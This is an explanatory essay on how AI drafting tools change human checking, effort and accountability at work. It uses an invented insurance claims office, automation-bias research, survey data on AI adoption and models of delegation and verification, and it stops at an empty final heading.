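# How AI tools change human checking, effort and responsibility at work

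## What changes when a machine drafts and a person signs

AI drafting tools produce a first version of a piece of work, such as a letter, a contract, a diagnosis or computer code, and a person then approves it. Most current tools run on generative AI, software that composes new text or images in response to a request in ordinary language. The approval, or *sign-off*, is the act by which a named person accepts the work and lets it take effect. Offices used sign-offs long before AI, such as when a manager signed a trainee's letter. But a person who receives a finished draft may not learn the facts of the case that they would have learned by writing it themselves.

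In an invented example, an insurance office has to write to a customer whose ceiling came down after a pipe leaked, saying that it will pay part of the claim. Without a tool, the claims handler opens the file, reads the surveyor's report, finds the policy clause on slow leaks, subtracts the excess (the part of any loss that the customer bears), writes the letter and signs it. Doing this work also checks the claim, though few people would call most of it checking. She has to look up the excess before she can type it, and if the leak began before the policy did, she will probably notice the date while looking for something else.

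The tool turns the file into a finished letter within seconds, including the clause number and sum. The handler reads the letter, perhaps checks the sum against the file, and signs.

The handler now decides how much checking to do. *Checking*, or verification, means the effort a person spends finding out whether the tool's output is right before using or approving it. When she wrote the letter herself, she had to do some of that work. With a draft, she can confirm every fact or none of them, and the customer receives the same letter either way.

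Effort has also moved between tasks and between people. The handler writes less and compares more. If she skims, the work may fall later to a team leader, the complaints desk, or the customer who has to call and argue. In the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026), a one-page opinion piece that presents no data, Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong argue that checking needs experienced staff, the scarcest people in a firm, and that firms are tempted by the expense to pass it down to juniors or treat it as a routine click. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports survey evidence for the polling company Gallup that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. This is what we would expect if effort had moved rather than disappeared, though people are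 poor judges of their own effort.

Responsibility for mistakes also becomes harder to assign. When the handler worked out the wrong sum herself, the mistake was hers. Now she still signs for the sum, perhaps late on a Friday, but the error may come from a program that a supplier built, the insurer bought, and a technician connected to last year's policy wording.

### Terms for what can go wrong

*Reliance* means acting on the tool's output, which is not wrong in itself. A handler who sends a correct draft has relied on the tool and saved some typing. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong, as when she sends a letter that gives last year's excess. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right, as when she retypes a correct letter because the one before it had a mistake. Both errors harm the office, but managers hear far more about overreliance because customers complain about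 wrong letters, not about time wasted retyping correct ones.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the system failed to flag. A handler shows it if the file and the draft give different sums, she has both on her screen, and she goes with the draft. *Complacency* is checking too little because the tool has usually been right. A complacent handler might never open the file. The two overlap, since people can open a file and barely look at it. A single bad letter doesn't prove either one, because even a careful reviewer will sometimes accept a well-hidden mistake, which counts as overreliance but doesn't show bias.

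In everyday use, "responsibility" means both a feeling and a fact, and the two can differ. *Perceived responsibility* is whom people regard as answerable for the work, themselves included. *Accountability* is who can be made to answer for it and bear the consequences. A handler may feel that the tool wrote the letter and still receive a written warning for it. She may also feel answerable for every word even though the insurer pays the compensation.

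Feeling accountable may affect how people check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. The researchers varied how accountable they held the pilots, and this made no significant difference to performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, so it may be that careful pilots are simply more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, so people's own accounts of how they check may be unreliable.

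### What earlier automation research found

Psychologists and engineers were studying this arrangement decades before generative AI, mostly in control rooms and cockpits. In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

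Both get harder with automation. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may take over as a novice, at a moment when something unusual has already gone wrong. The first generation of watchers gets by on skills it learned doing the job by hand, which later generations will not have. As for watching, Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log. People can write down numbers, she observed, without noticing what they are. (Anyone who has initialled a stack of forms will recognise this.)

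Only part of her argument applies to office work. Her operators had minutes or seconds to rescue a chemical plant, while a letter stays as it is until somebody sends it, so a handler could in principle spend the whole afternoon on it. But her points about fading skill and attention don't depend on an emergency, and a daily target for letters can restore much of the time pressure.

Bainbridge argued mainly from engineering experience, while *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The students without the computer did better. Those who had it made *errors of omission*, missing events that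 the computer failed to announce, and *errors of commission*, following its recommendations even though their instruments showed otherwise. A handler at the claims office makes an error of omission by overlooking a lapsed policy because the tool raised no warning, and an error of commission by sending the tool's wrong sum when the right one is in plain view.

Such aids can also improve people's performance. A related experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared people's responses to identical events with and without an aid. The aid caused errors of omission when it failed but modestly improved performance on all the other events. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is, so studying only the failures can't show whether people are better off without it.

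Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research of this kind in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people put their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when several tasks competed for people's attention, as they do in most offices. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

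### What generative AI adds

The aids in those experiments only announced an event or recommended an action, and a person could list in advance most of the ways they might fail. A machine-drafted claims letter can contain the wrong sum, cite a clause from another policy, leave out the customer's right to appeal, or be accurate but cruel in tone. The next letter may go wrong in a way the handler has never seen.

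She also gets less help from the draft in finding mistakes. A trainee who does not understand the leak clause tends to write a muddled paragraph about it, and an experienced reader slows down there. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares supervising generative AI to supervising a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, gives few clues about where to look, and bears no responsibility for what follows. The fluent writing may also mislead her, since people tend to judge material that is easy to read as more likely to be true.

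Feigh also argues that people who write a letter generally know when they have finished, while people who check one have no obvious point at which to stop, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. If they find a mistake, they have to check the correction too. Her essay applies older findings about reading, memory and monitoring to a new kind of tool, and she cautions that the studies do not establish how much effort checking takes in general. Some drafts are quick to check. For example, a handler can compare one sum with one line of a file in a few seconds.

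### Why better models still need checking

The models behind these tools are improving fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes steady gains on the available benchmarks, and by some measures the gains are accelerating. It is reasonable to expect fewer mistakes per letter each year and to ask why anyone should keep checking.

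If a share *e* of drafts contain an error and reviewers find a share *c* of those errors (the *catch rate*), the share of letters that go out wrong is *e* × (1 − *c*). If a tool makes a mistake in 10 drafts out of 100 and reviewers find 8 of them, 2 wrong letters go out. If a better model makes only 4 mistakes in 100, but reviewers have grown used to clean drafts and find only half, 2 wrong letters still go out. If they have stopped reading, 4 do, which is worse than before the upgrade. Catch rates need not fall that far, and where they hold steady, the better model means fewer wrong letters. But there is reason to expect some fall. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and Feigh points to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most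 successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may call for the greatest investment in training.

Checking a draft is worthwhile when *e* × *c* × *L* is greater than *k*, where *L* is the harm a missed error would do, measured in minutes of somebody's time, and *k* is the number of minutes the check takes. If the error rate *e* is 1 in 100, the catch rate *c* is one half and a check takes five minutes, *L* has to exceed 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A letter that wrongly refuses to rehouse a family after a fire very likely does that much harm, while a misspelt street name does far less. As *e* falls, fewer letters justify a full check, and those that still do are the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

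To use that rule, though, the office has to know *e* for its own letters, which it can only learn by having people check some of them. A benchmark score can't replace these checks, because some errors don't come from the model. If the handler agreed by telephone to extend a deadline and never noted it in the file, even the best model will draft a letter with the wrong date.

People also tend to give a better tool harder work. Feigh expects the burden of checking to grow when AI helps people produce work beyond their ability to evaluate. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process control: managers set a person an impossible task if they install a computer because human judgement is not good enough and then ask that person to judge the computer's decisions.

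### How common this way of working is

In Gallup's ongoing survey *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of American employees said in August 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other industries.

Official figures count businesses instead, and are lower. The latest is 25.0% of US establishments, from an analysis of a Census Bureau survey by the bank Goldman Sachs, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 the share was between 17% and 20%, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the survey question has changed. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super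 Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and then broadened the question to any business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI. It is not known whether the new name changes people's answers.

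Estimates of AI use at work depend on whom researchers survey and how they weight firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. That figure counts a corner shop the same as an insurer with thousands of staff, and weighting the firms by employment raised it to 32%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

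Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 45% of workers use AI for their job at least monthly. Only 9% of workers say that it saves them eight hours a week or more, but they account for over half of all the hours saved. Makridis analysed Gallup data in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026) and found that, by early 2026, the percentage who used AI several times a week was in the low forties among senior leaders and the low twenties among staff who manage nobody. So the people with the most authority to sign off work are also more likely to have AI draft it.

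*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use generative AI most often for writing, document analysis and information search, and that two-thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks. Workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. An insurer's list of approved software may therefore omit the tool its claims handlers already use to write letters.

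## Mapping the workflow and setting a baseline

Finding out how a drafting tool has changed an office's work requires a description of that work before the tool and now. The procedure manual is a poor source for either, because it lists the steps people are supposed to take. It is better to follow a few real letters from the opened claim to the post room and note who handled them.

The map starts with the *unit of work*, which is whatever the office counts. At the invented insurance office, this is one letter to a customer. The choice of unit affects the results because a wrong letter and its correction count as two letters but only one claim, so an office that counts letters looks busier the more mistakes it corrects. The map then shows who or what writes the draft, which used to be the handler and is now the tool. Then it should list each check, including who does it, how many letters it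 covers and what the person compares the letter with. The comparison matters because a handler who reads a draft without opening the claim file can notice a rude sentence but can't tell whether the excess is wrong.

The map should include what happens after the handler signs off, because some errors get through. If a customer spots a mistake and rings the complaints desk, the desk may send a corrected letter without telling the handler, who learns nothing from it. Customers who don't know that the sum is too low may never ring. The map should also name the person who can stop the process. Any handler can hold back one letter, but if the tool puts last year's excess into every draft, somebody has to be able to switch it off for the whole office.

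Comparing the old map with the new one can also reveal lost checks that nobody had listed, such as noticing the date of a leak while writing the letter.

### The Dagstuhl template

A more detailed form for this job came out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the official report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the seminar's main outcome as a general framework for *human oversight*, the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed the framework and an accompanying template in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They count something as oversight only if someone has deliberately assigned people to do it, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

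The template has twelve fields. Four describe the work itself (the *task layer*), four describe the people who watch over it (the *oversight layer*), and four describe what those people do (the *process*). The claims office might fill it in like this:

| Field | What to write down | The claims office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Task layer** | | |
| Task | Goals, risks, measurable outcomes | Tell customers correctly what the insurer will pay; the main risk is a wrong sum; count letters sent and the share that are wrong |
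| AI system | Inputs, outputs, autonomy, known failures | Turns the claim file into a draft; cannot send it; has no record of phone calls that nobody noted |
| Humans | Skills, discretion, duties, intentions | Ten trained handlers, free to edit or discard any draft, each trying to finish 40 letters a day |
| Organisation | Reporting lines, rules, resources | Handlers report to a team leader and have ten minutes per letter |
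| **Oversight layer** | | |
| Oversight task | Purpose, goals, ways the oversight could fail | Find wrong drafts before they go out; handler and team leader may each assume that the other checked the sum |
| Technology (optional) | Dashboards, warnings, logs, and how they fail | A warning when the sum in the letter differs from the file, which is no help if the file is wrong |
| Personnel | Skills, authority, responsibility, intentions | Handlers for single letters, the team leader for patterns, a compliance officer for breaches of the rules |
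| Organisation | Teams, procedures, reporting routes, constraints | An error log; an hour a week for the team leader to read it |
| **Process** | | |
| Monitor | Signals, how to interpret them, how often | Every draft against its file; the error log weekly |
| Assess risk | How to judge what a problem could lead to | Would the mistake change what the customer receives or does next? |
| Decide | Rules or judgement, and a record of reasons | Correct a single mistake; report a repeated one |
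| Intervene | Possible actions and when to take them | Handlers correct or hold a letter; the team leader switches the tool off |

Gaube and colleagues recommend completing the oversight and process fields separately for up to three levels of overseer. *Real-time* overseers deal with single outputs, *systemic* overseers look for patterns across many outputs and can have the system changed, and *compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. The entries describe roles, so one person can appear more than once. The handler, for example, is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer, and so is responsible for holding letters back while trying to finish 40 a day.

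In their hiring example, which is close to office work, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, and a hiring manager decides whom to invite. Poor sound leads to bad transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and that can lower their scores. On the completed form, the manager can ignore the score for one applicant, but only the technicians and compliance officers can stop the system. Filling in the form also exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

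That is useful to discover on paper, but it is thin evidence for the template. Sub-teams of the co-authors completed all four of the test cases, and nobody compared the errors of workplaces that used the form with those of workplaces that didn't. The form also has no separate field for what happens to an error after sign-off, so an office should add one, as the instructions allow. (Documents that the law requires are a separate matter.)

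### The claims office in numbers

Before the tool, the office's 10 handlers wrote 200 letters a day at 20 minutes each, and 3% of those letters, or 6 a day, went out wrong. Now the same 10 people review 400 AI drafts a day at 10 minutes each. Their combined working time is still 4,000 minutes a day, or 6 hours 40 minutes per handler, but 5% of the drafts, or 20 a day, are wrong.

The *break-even catch rate* is the catch rate at which finished work has the same error rate as before the tool arrived. With *e* again the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* the catch rate, setting *e* × (1 − *c*) equal to the old error rate, *e*₀, gives

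*c* = 1 − *e*₀/*e* = 1 − 3/5 = 40%.

If reviewers catch 70% of the 20 wrong drafts, 6 go out, which is 1.5% of 400. If they catch 40%, 12 go out, which is 3%, the same rate as before.

Twelve wrong letters a day is still twice as many as the office used to send. To keep the number at six, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the wrong letters. The right threshold depends on what the extra 200 letters are for. If they go to customers who would otherwise have waited weeks, the error rate seems a fair standard. If the complaints desk can handle only six angry callers a day, the number of wrong letters matters more.

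The calculation assumes that reviewers add no errors, but reviewers sometimes change a sum that was right. If they introduced an error into 1 in 100 of the 380 good drafts, about 4 more wrong letters would go out each day, and the break-even catch rate would rise from 40% to 59%.

The break-even catch rate also depends heavily on the old error rate, which many offices never measured. It is 60% if 2% of the old letters were wrong, but only 20% if 4% were. If an office guesses the old error rate, a high guess can make almost any reviewer look adequate.

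### Finding out what the tool caused

Suppose the share of wrong letters falls from 3% to 1.5% after the tool arrives. A simple *before-and-after comparison* attributes the whole improvement to the tool. It needs only two measurements, but it assumes that nothing else affecting errors changed in between. That assumption fails at the claims office, where the daily target doubled in the same month, halving the time for each letter. The supplier might also have replaced the model, or a dry spring might have brought fewer of the difficult leak claims. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

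A *staggered rollout* gives the tool to some people earlier than others, so that those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose five handlers start in March, and their error rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. Over the same weeks, the rate among five handlers still waiting falls from 3% to 2.5% because the surveyors have a clearer form. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimate of the tool's effect, a reduction of 1 percentage point. Statisticians call this *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and that the waiting group didn't change its habits in anticipation. The second group has to wait for the tool, and both groups need equally good records.

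The usual problem in setting a baseline is that the first people to get a tool are not typical. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, with managers choosing when each agent got it. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group had already been resolving 2.0 before they got the assistant, so more than a third of the gap was not due to AI. The estimated gain was 23.9% when the researchers controlled only for time and location, and 15.2% when they also controlled for differences between individual agents and for experience.

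Comparing people with their own past removes the effect of fixed differences in ability. It doesn't help if the eager ones were also improving faster, so the office should use several months of earlier records to check that the two groups were changing at the same rate. A model upgrade partway through also complicates the comparison, because early starters may have used two versions and late starters only one. Once the last group has the tool, no comparison group remains.

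*Random assignment* lets chance, rather than eagerness, decide who gets access. The groups should then differ, on average, only in access. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) says that an organisation can also randomise the date of access or, where everybody already has the tool, who receives training or encouragement to use it. A small office can draw lots by day or by case. If five of the ten handlers used the tool each day, 20 working days would give 100 handler-days with it and 100 without. However, people who keep switching between two ways of working may get confused, and may not behave as they would after settling into one.

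Randomised trials in real workplaces often run into practical problems. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of an early coding assistant. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the company ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for the tool. Accenture's trial had only 320 participants. The third company randomised the order of its rollout, but some teams got the tool just six weeks before others. Combining all three trials, the paper estimates that developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. Even with 4,867 developers, the standard error was about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. A one-month trial with ten handlers is therefore too small to measure a small effect reliably.

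When only some people take up a tool, the effect of having access differs from the effect of using it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomised access to Microsoft's office assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Access cut the time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For workers who became regular users because they were given access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the smaller number. Some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway, and both groups could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the benefit of this assistant over whatever people were already using.

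Colleagues who share a tool blur the comparison in a similar way, because a handler without access can ask the person at the next desk to run a difficult letter through it. Assigning the tool by team reduces this, but an office with two teams then has only two units to compare, and any difference might just reflect who leads them. If only the handlers with the tool have to write 40 letters a day, randomisation can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the new target. To measure the effect of the tool alone, the office would have to give both groups the same time per letter.

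### Why the baseline comes first

A *baseline* is a record of the work before the tool arrives. The break-even catch rate and any comparison of changes over time depend on it. A baseline helps even in a randomised trial. Dillon and colleagues could have compared their two groups at the end without bias, but workers varied so much that including several months of earlier records made the estimates far more precise.

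For the claims office, a good baseline would include minutes per letter, complaints, and the results of rechecking a random sample of finished letters against their files. The sample has to be fairly large. If 6 letters out of 200 are wrong, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. If 60 out of 2,000 are wrong, the range narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%, but at ten minutes a letter, rechecking them would take the whole office a week. After rollout, the office should keep the tool's unedited drafts, since the finished letters alone won't show how many drafts were wrong before staff corrected them.

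A baseline needs to cover more than speed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an AI assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, which was the objective measure of quality. An office that had recorded only speed and satisfaction would have considered the assistant a clear success.

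A fair comparison is much harder once people depend on the tool. In August 2025 the research organisation METR (2026) began an experiment with 57 software developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI sped up the work, because the missing tasks were likely to be those where AI helped most.

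An office that took no baseline can still reconstruct part of one. Old letters and claim files usually survive, so reviewers can recheck a random sample of them mixed with recent letters, with the dates hidden so they can't tell old from new. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* also suggests looking for existing management information and surveys. Records of speed tend to be more complete than records of quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, had chat times for every agent but quality measures for only some, because subcontractors hadn't collected them consistently. The office probably can't recover how carefully handlers used to check. Asking them now is a weak substitute, given that the pilots studied by Mosier and her colleagues "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

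Switching the tool off for a week won't show how the office worked before it had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support agents still worked faster during software outages than they had before the assistant arrived, apparently because they had learned from it. But staff who have lost practice might do worse than they used to. A team that hasn't received the tool yet gives a better baseline, and the office should measure that team's work before the tool arrives.

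## Predicting where checking will weaken

Before running any test, an office can roughly predict whether its reviewers will reach the break-even catch rate. It can ask how much time and effort checking takes each reviewer and what she gains from it. At the claims office, the handler spends time checking, but most of the benefit of a caught error goes to the customer, who gets the right sum, and to the insurer, which avoids a complaint. If she weighs only her own effort and benefit, she may check less than the insurer would like, even if she is diligent and judges the tool's quality correctly.

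### A model of delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. A worker with a task chooses *d*, the probability that she delegates it to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking the AI's output, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she discards the output and does the task herself.

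Suppose she gets the task right by hand with probability *H*, and the tool gets it right with probability *T*. Her catch rate, φ, rises with *s*. The chance that the finished work is right is then

success = (1 − *d*) × *H* + *d* × [*T* + (1 − *T*) × φ × *H*].

The last term covers the drafts that were wrong, that she caught, and that she then replaced with correct work of her own. If doing the task by hand costs her *M*, checking costs *s* and the tool is free, her expected cost is

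cost = (1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × [*s* + (1 − *T*) × φ × *M*].

So she pays twice for a caught error, once to find it and once to redo the work. Her utility, meaning how well off she is overall, is

*B* × success − *L* × (1 − success) − cost,

where *B* is what she gains if the work is right and *L* is what she loses if it is wrong. The institution's utility has the same form, but it has more at stake in the result and bears only part of her cost. She chooses *d* and *s* to suit herself, and the institution can't control either.

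Workers differ in two abilities. The first, α, is how well they catch errors for a given amount of checking effort. The second, β, is how easily they do the job by hand.

### A worked example

In the paper's main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time by hand, and the tool is right 65% of the time. In arbitrary units, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of the worker's cost. The catch rate is φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), and manual work costs 5 × (1 − β), or 2.5 for a worker with β = 0.5.

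| What the worker does | Success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Weak checker (α = 0.1): delegates, checks nothing | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Strong checker (α = 1): delegates and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The weak checker skips checking because the effort outweighs the gain. The tool is wrong on 35% of tasks, and catching an error is worth 8 points to her on average (a 75% chance of gaining the 14 points between failure and success, minus 2.5 for redoing the work). Catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 points per task. Her first bit of effort gains 2.8 × 2α points for every point she gives up, which is 0.56 at her α of 0.1. The gain exceeds the effort only when α is above about 0.18.

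The strong checker puts in an effort of about 0.68 and catches 58% of the tool's errors. Workers in between check, but too little. The institution does better than it did with manual work only once α passes about 0.37, and the success rate doesn't recover to 75% until α reaches about 0.47. An office that confirmed only that its staff were doing some checking could miss that they were doing too little.

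The worker's utility is linear in *d*, so except in a tie she does best by delegating everything or nothing. Small differences between workers can therefore produce very different behaviour. For example, among weak checkers with α = 0.1, a worker whose manual cost is 1.3 does every task by hand, while one whose manual cost is 1.5 delegates every task and checks none of them.

Better checking ability can also make a worker switch abruptly to delegation. A fast worker with a manual cost of 1 works by hand until her checking ability, α, reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of about 0.75. At that point the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0. A short course in spotting errors might have this effect if it made people just confident enough to stop doing the writing themselves.

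### Why a better tool can mean less checking

By the same arithmetic, a more accurate tool can lead to worse results. A weak checker with a manual cost of 1.25 works by hand when the tool is right 65% of the time. When it is right 70% of the time, she delegates without checking, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 70% and the institution's utility from 7.1 to 6.2.

A tool that is wrong a third of the time is a poor guide to current tools, so we can rerun the example with β = 0.5 using the claims office's figures, where handlers are right 97% of the time and drafts 95%. If everything else stays the same, checking becomes worthwhile only when α is above about 0.90. Even the strong checker, who caught 58% of the errors before, now catches 5%. The insurer, by its own utility, would want her to catch about 65%. The exact percentages mean little because the stakes are invented, but the fall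 is large because the benefit of checking depends on how often there is an error to find.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), which predates the current drafting tools, models how a person's effort falls as an AI improves. In the model, a firm wants the best of several options. The AI identifies it with probability *E*, and the person identifies it with a probability equal to her effort. In the simplest case, when the AI has the final say, she does best by choosing an effort of 1 − *E*. With *E* at 0.8, she chooses an effort of 0.2, because 80% of the time her work would make no difference. Giving her the final say slows this decline if she likes the AI's choices less than her own.

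If she and the firm want the same thing, she and the AI together succeed 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of the time. Without the AI, she would have made a full effort and always succeeded. The difference is this stark only because the example assumes that an unaided person always succeeds, but Athey and colleagues concluded that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI. The AI in their example also recommends nothing when it hasn't found the answer, whereas a drafting tool produces a letter either way, so the person has to notice the failure as well as make up for it.

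### An early test on recruiters

In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this kind of crowding-out on 181 professional recruiters. The AI was a scoring algorithm, not a text generator. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

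Participants were randomly assigned to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a practically perfect one. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They all judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then the 32 that counted without feedback.

Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The good AI raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the bad AI by 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the bad AI's advantage was about 0.2 points, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06. The effect on time was clearer. The bad AI raised the time recruiters spent on an application from about 20 seconds without AI to about 30. With the good AI they spent about 19 seconds, which was not measurably less than without AI. The number of times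 they clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly.

The HBS AI Institute's recent retrospective, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking". That is fair for the results on time but overstates those on accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, against about 74% for the recruiters using it. The recruiters must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. This is underreliance, which hardly fits the idea that they had stopped paying attention. Collins also points out that the accuracy figure was not the only difference between the instructions. They said the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording alone might have changed how recruiters behaved, and Collins doubts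 that the accuracy result would replicate. However, an online fact-checking experiment found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

### Rare errors

A handler who checks 40 drafts a day, 5% of them wrong, gets two wrong drafts a day. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, she gets one a week, and if she catches half of those, she finds one every two weeks. All her other checks in that time find nothing wrong.

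In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a reviewer should spend on each draft to minimise total time, including the time others lose when she misses an error. Checking saves time only when the error rate is above a threshold. This threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time lost by missing an error rather than repairing it. Suppose a claims handler needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and 20 to rewrite the letter, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/(600 − 20), or about 0.9%. She should check each draft for about 9 minutes if 5% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are.

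In both cases, about 0.9% of letters go out wrong. In Lijo's model, a better tool saves a well-informed reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold, when she stops checking. This assumes she counts the whole 600 minutes. If the handler counts only 60 of them, as an awkward talk with her team leader, her threshold rises to 5/40, or 12.5%, and she has no reason to check a tool that is wrong 5% of the time.

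Paying workers for accuracy can encourage them to check AI output, but it becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 5% to 0.5% therefore multiplies that minimum by ten. More complex schemes can slow the growth, but no scheme based only on observed accuracy avoids it. The proof assumes that workers care only about money and effort. Many presumably also care about the people their decisions affect, so the problem should be milder in real offices. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that firms facing these costs may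 reasonably delay adopting a better tool, or use it without oversight and accept occasional failures.

Motivation is only part of the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that checking each output properly can take more effort as the outputs improve, because people tend to miss rare targets, as airport screeners do. A bonus might persuade a handler to read every draft, but she may still miss an error if she hasn't seen one for two weeks.

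### Time pressure and quotas

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the time or attention that a worker can spend. When the limit is tight, some people who would have preferred to work by hand no longer can, and the weak checkers among them delegate without checking instead. The limit also rules out the most thorough checks.

The claims office has built such a limit into its target. Forty letters at 20 minutes each would take over 13 hours, so a handler who distrusts the tool can't go back to writing everything herself. The target also penalises her for finding mistakes. If she catches both of the day's wrong drafts and rewrites them from scratch, she uses 40 of her 400 minutes and has 9 minutes left for each draft instead of 10. A colleague who misses both keeps the full 10 minutes and looks at least as productive on the daily count.

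Direct studies of how quotas affect the checking of AI output are hard to find, so this prediction rests on the model and some arithmetic. It is consistent with other research. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, identifies incentive structures as a driver of overreliance. An office could easily test the prediction by leaving rewritten letters out of the target for a month and seeing whether handlers report more errors.

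### How far to trust the model

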